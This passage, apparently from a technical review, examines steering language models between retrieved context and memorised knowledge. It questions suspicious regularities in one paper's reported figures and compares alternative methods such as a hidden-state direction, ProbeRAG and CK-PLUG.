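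The transfer results have a similar problem. The eight early-layer comparisons are identical to three decimal places in Llama, Qwen and Mistral. In Llama's middle layers, the eight advantages rise from 0.409 to 0.444 in exact steps of 0.005. The same estimate, 0.412 with an interval of 0.364 to 0.460, appears for both the 110 NQSwap questions and 777 questions from ConflictQA.

The side-effect figures in the comparison of updates can't come from those 110 questions, because no whole number of correct answers out of 110 gives 97.8%. Elsewhere, the paper attributes PC1's figures to the 777 ConflictQA questions, where 760 correct answers would give 97.8%. For Qwen, it reports the same percentage on 617 questions, but 603 correct answers would give 97.7% and 604 would give 97.9%. Averaging over several runs could explain this mismatch.

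A fault in the code that produced the tables might account for some of these patterns, but the paper doesn't explain them. Yu and colleagues reran 1,863 of the model runs and got matching outputs, although they note that this doesn't independently reproduce the analysis. The public files also omit some information needed to rebuild the maps between models. Until another group repeats the work, it is safer not to rely on the exact sizes of the effects or on the claim that PC1 has so few side effects.

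### Other ways to adjust reliance

The general finding that a single direction can change which source a model follows has better support, because other groups have found it too. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) average the hidden states for questions without a passage, subtract the average for the same questions with a conflict passage, and add a multiple of the result at one layer. On NQSwap, this raised the share of remembered answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2-9B. Pushing Llama the other way had a smaller effect, raising the share of contextual answers from 49.4% to 55.5%.

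The side effects were larger than Yu and colleagues report. On conflict-free questions that the model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to between 80.8% and 98.0% when Lou and colleagues pushed the model towards memory, and to between 85.5% and 91.7% when they pushed it towards the context. The models, questions and updates differ, so these results don't contradict Yu and colleagues' 97.8%, but they suggest that such small side effects are not typical.

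Lou and colleagues also fitted directions using passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant. These directions were very similar to the original one and had much of the same effect. On one dataset, the original direction raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the direction fitted on agreeing passages raised it to 72.6%. The original direction therefore partly represents whether the prompt contains a passage. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem because both of their prompts contain a passage.

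ProbeRAG, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, uses a probe to decide where to intervene. It splits the retrieved text into single statements and discards those least relevant to the question. The probe then reads the model's hidden state for each remaining statement and predicts whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory. ProbeRAG marks the conflicting statements, and Gao and colleagues fine-tune the model to pay more attention to them, using the loss

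L = (1 − λ) L_answer + λ L_attention

The first term is the usual training loss, and the second is high when later words pay little attention to the marked statements.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was 97.3% accurate on data like its training data and between 82% and 88% accurate on three other datasets. Better probes led to better answers, with F1 scores on one dataset of 60.3 for a random probe, 74.4 for the standard one and 76.3 for a stronger one. Accuracy peaked when the attention setting λ was between 0.1 and 0.3, then fell as λ increased. The probe detects whether a statement conflicts with the model's memory, not which source the model uses. If the two agree, the probe can't show which one the model will use. Most of the tests also counted the passage's answer as correct even when the passage was false, so a high score partly reflects the model's tendency to follow the passage regardless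 of its accuracy.

*Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the output probabilities instead of the hidden states. Its method, CK-PLUG, measures how the context changes the model's uncertainty about each token and treats certain changes as signs of a conflict. A single setting, α, then controls how much the model relies on each source, without changing its weights. Varying α moved Llama-2-7B's average memory ratio, which measures how often it answers from memory, between 14.9% and 70.3%. In the tests by Lou and colleagues, CK-PLUG raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of remembered answers on NQSwap to 54.5%, almost as high as their own method did, so hidden states may not offer much advantage for this purpose.

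An operator would still have to decide which source to trust more. Bi and colleagues recommend relying more on the context when the model is out of date or the documents are of high quality, and more on memory when the retrieved text is noisy or someone may have tampered with it. CK-PLUG can also set α automatically from the model's confidence in each source. But a model can be confident about an outdated dosage, so the automatic setting could favour that dosage over the operator's correction.
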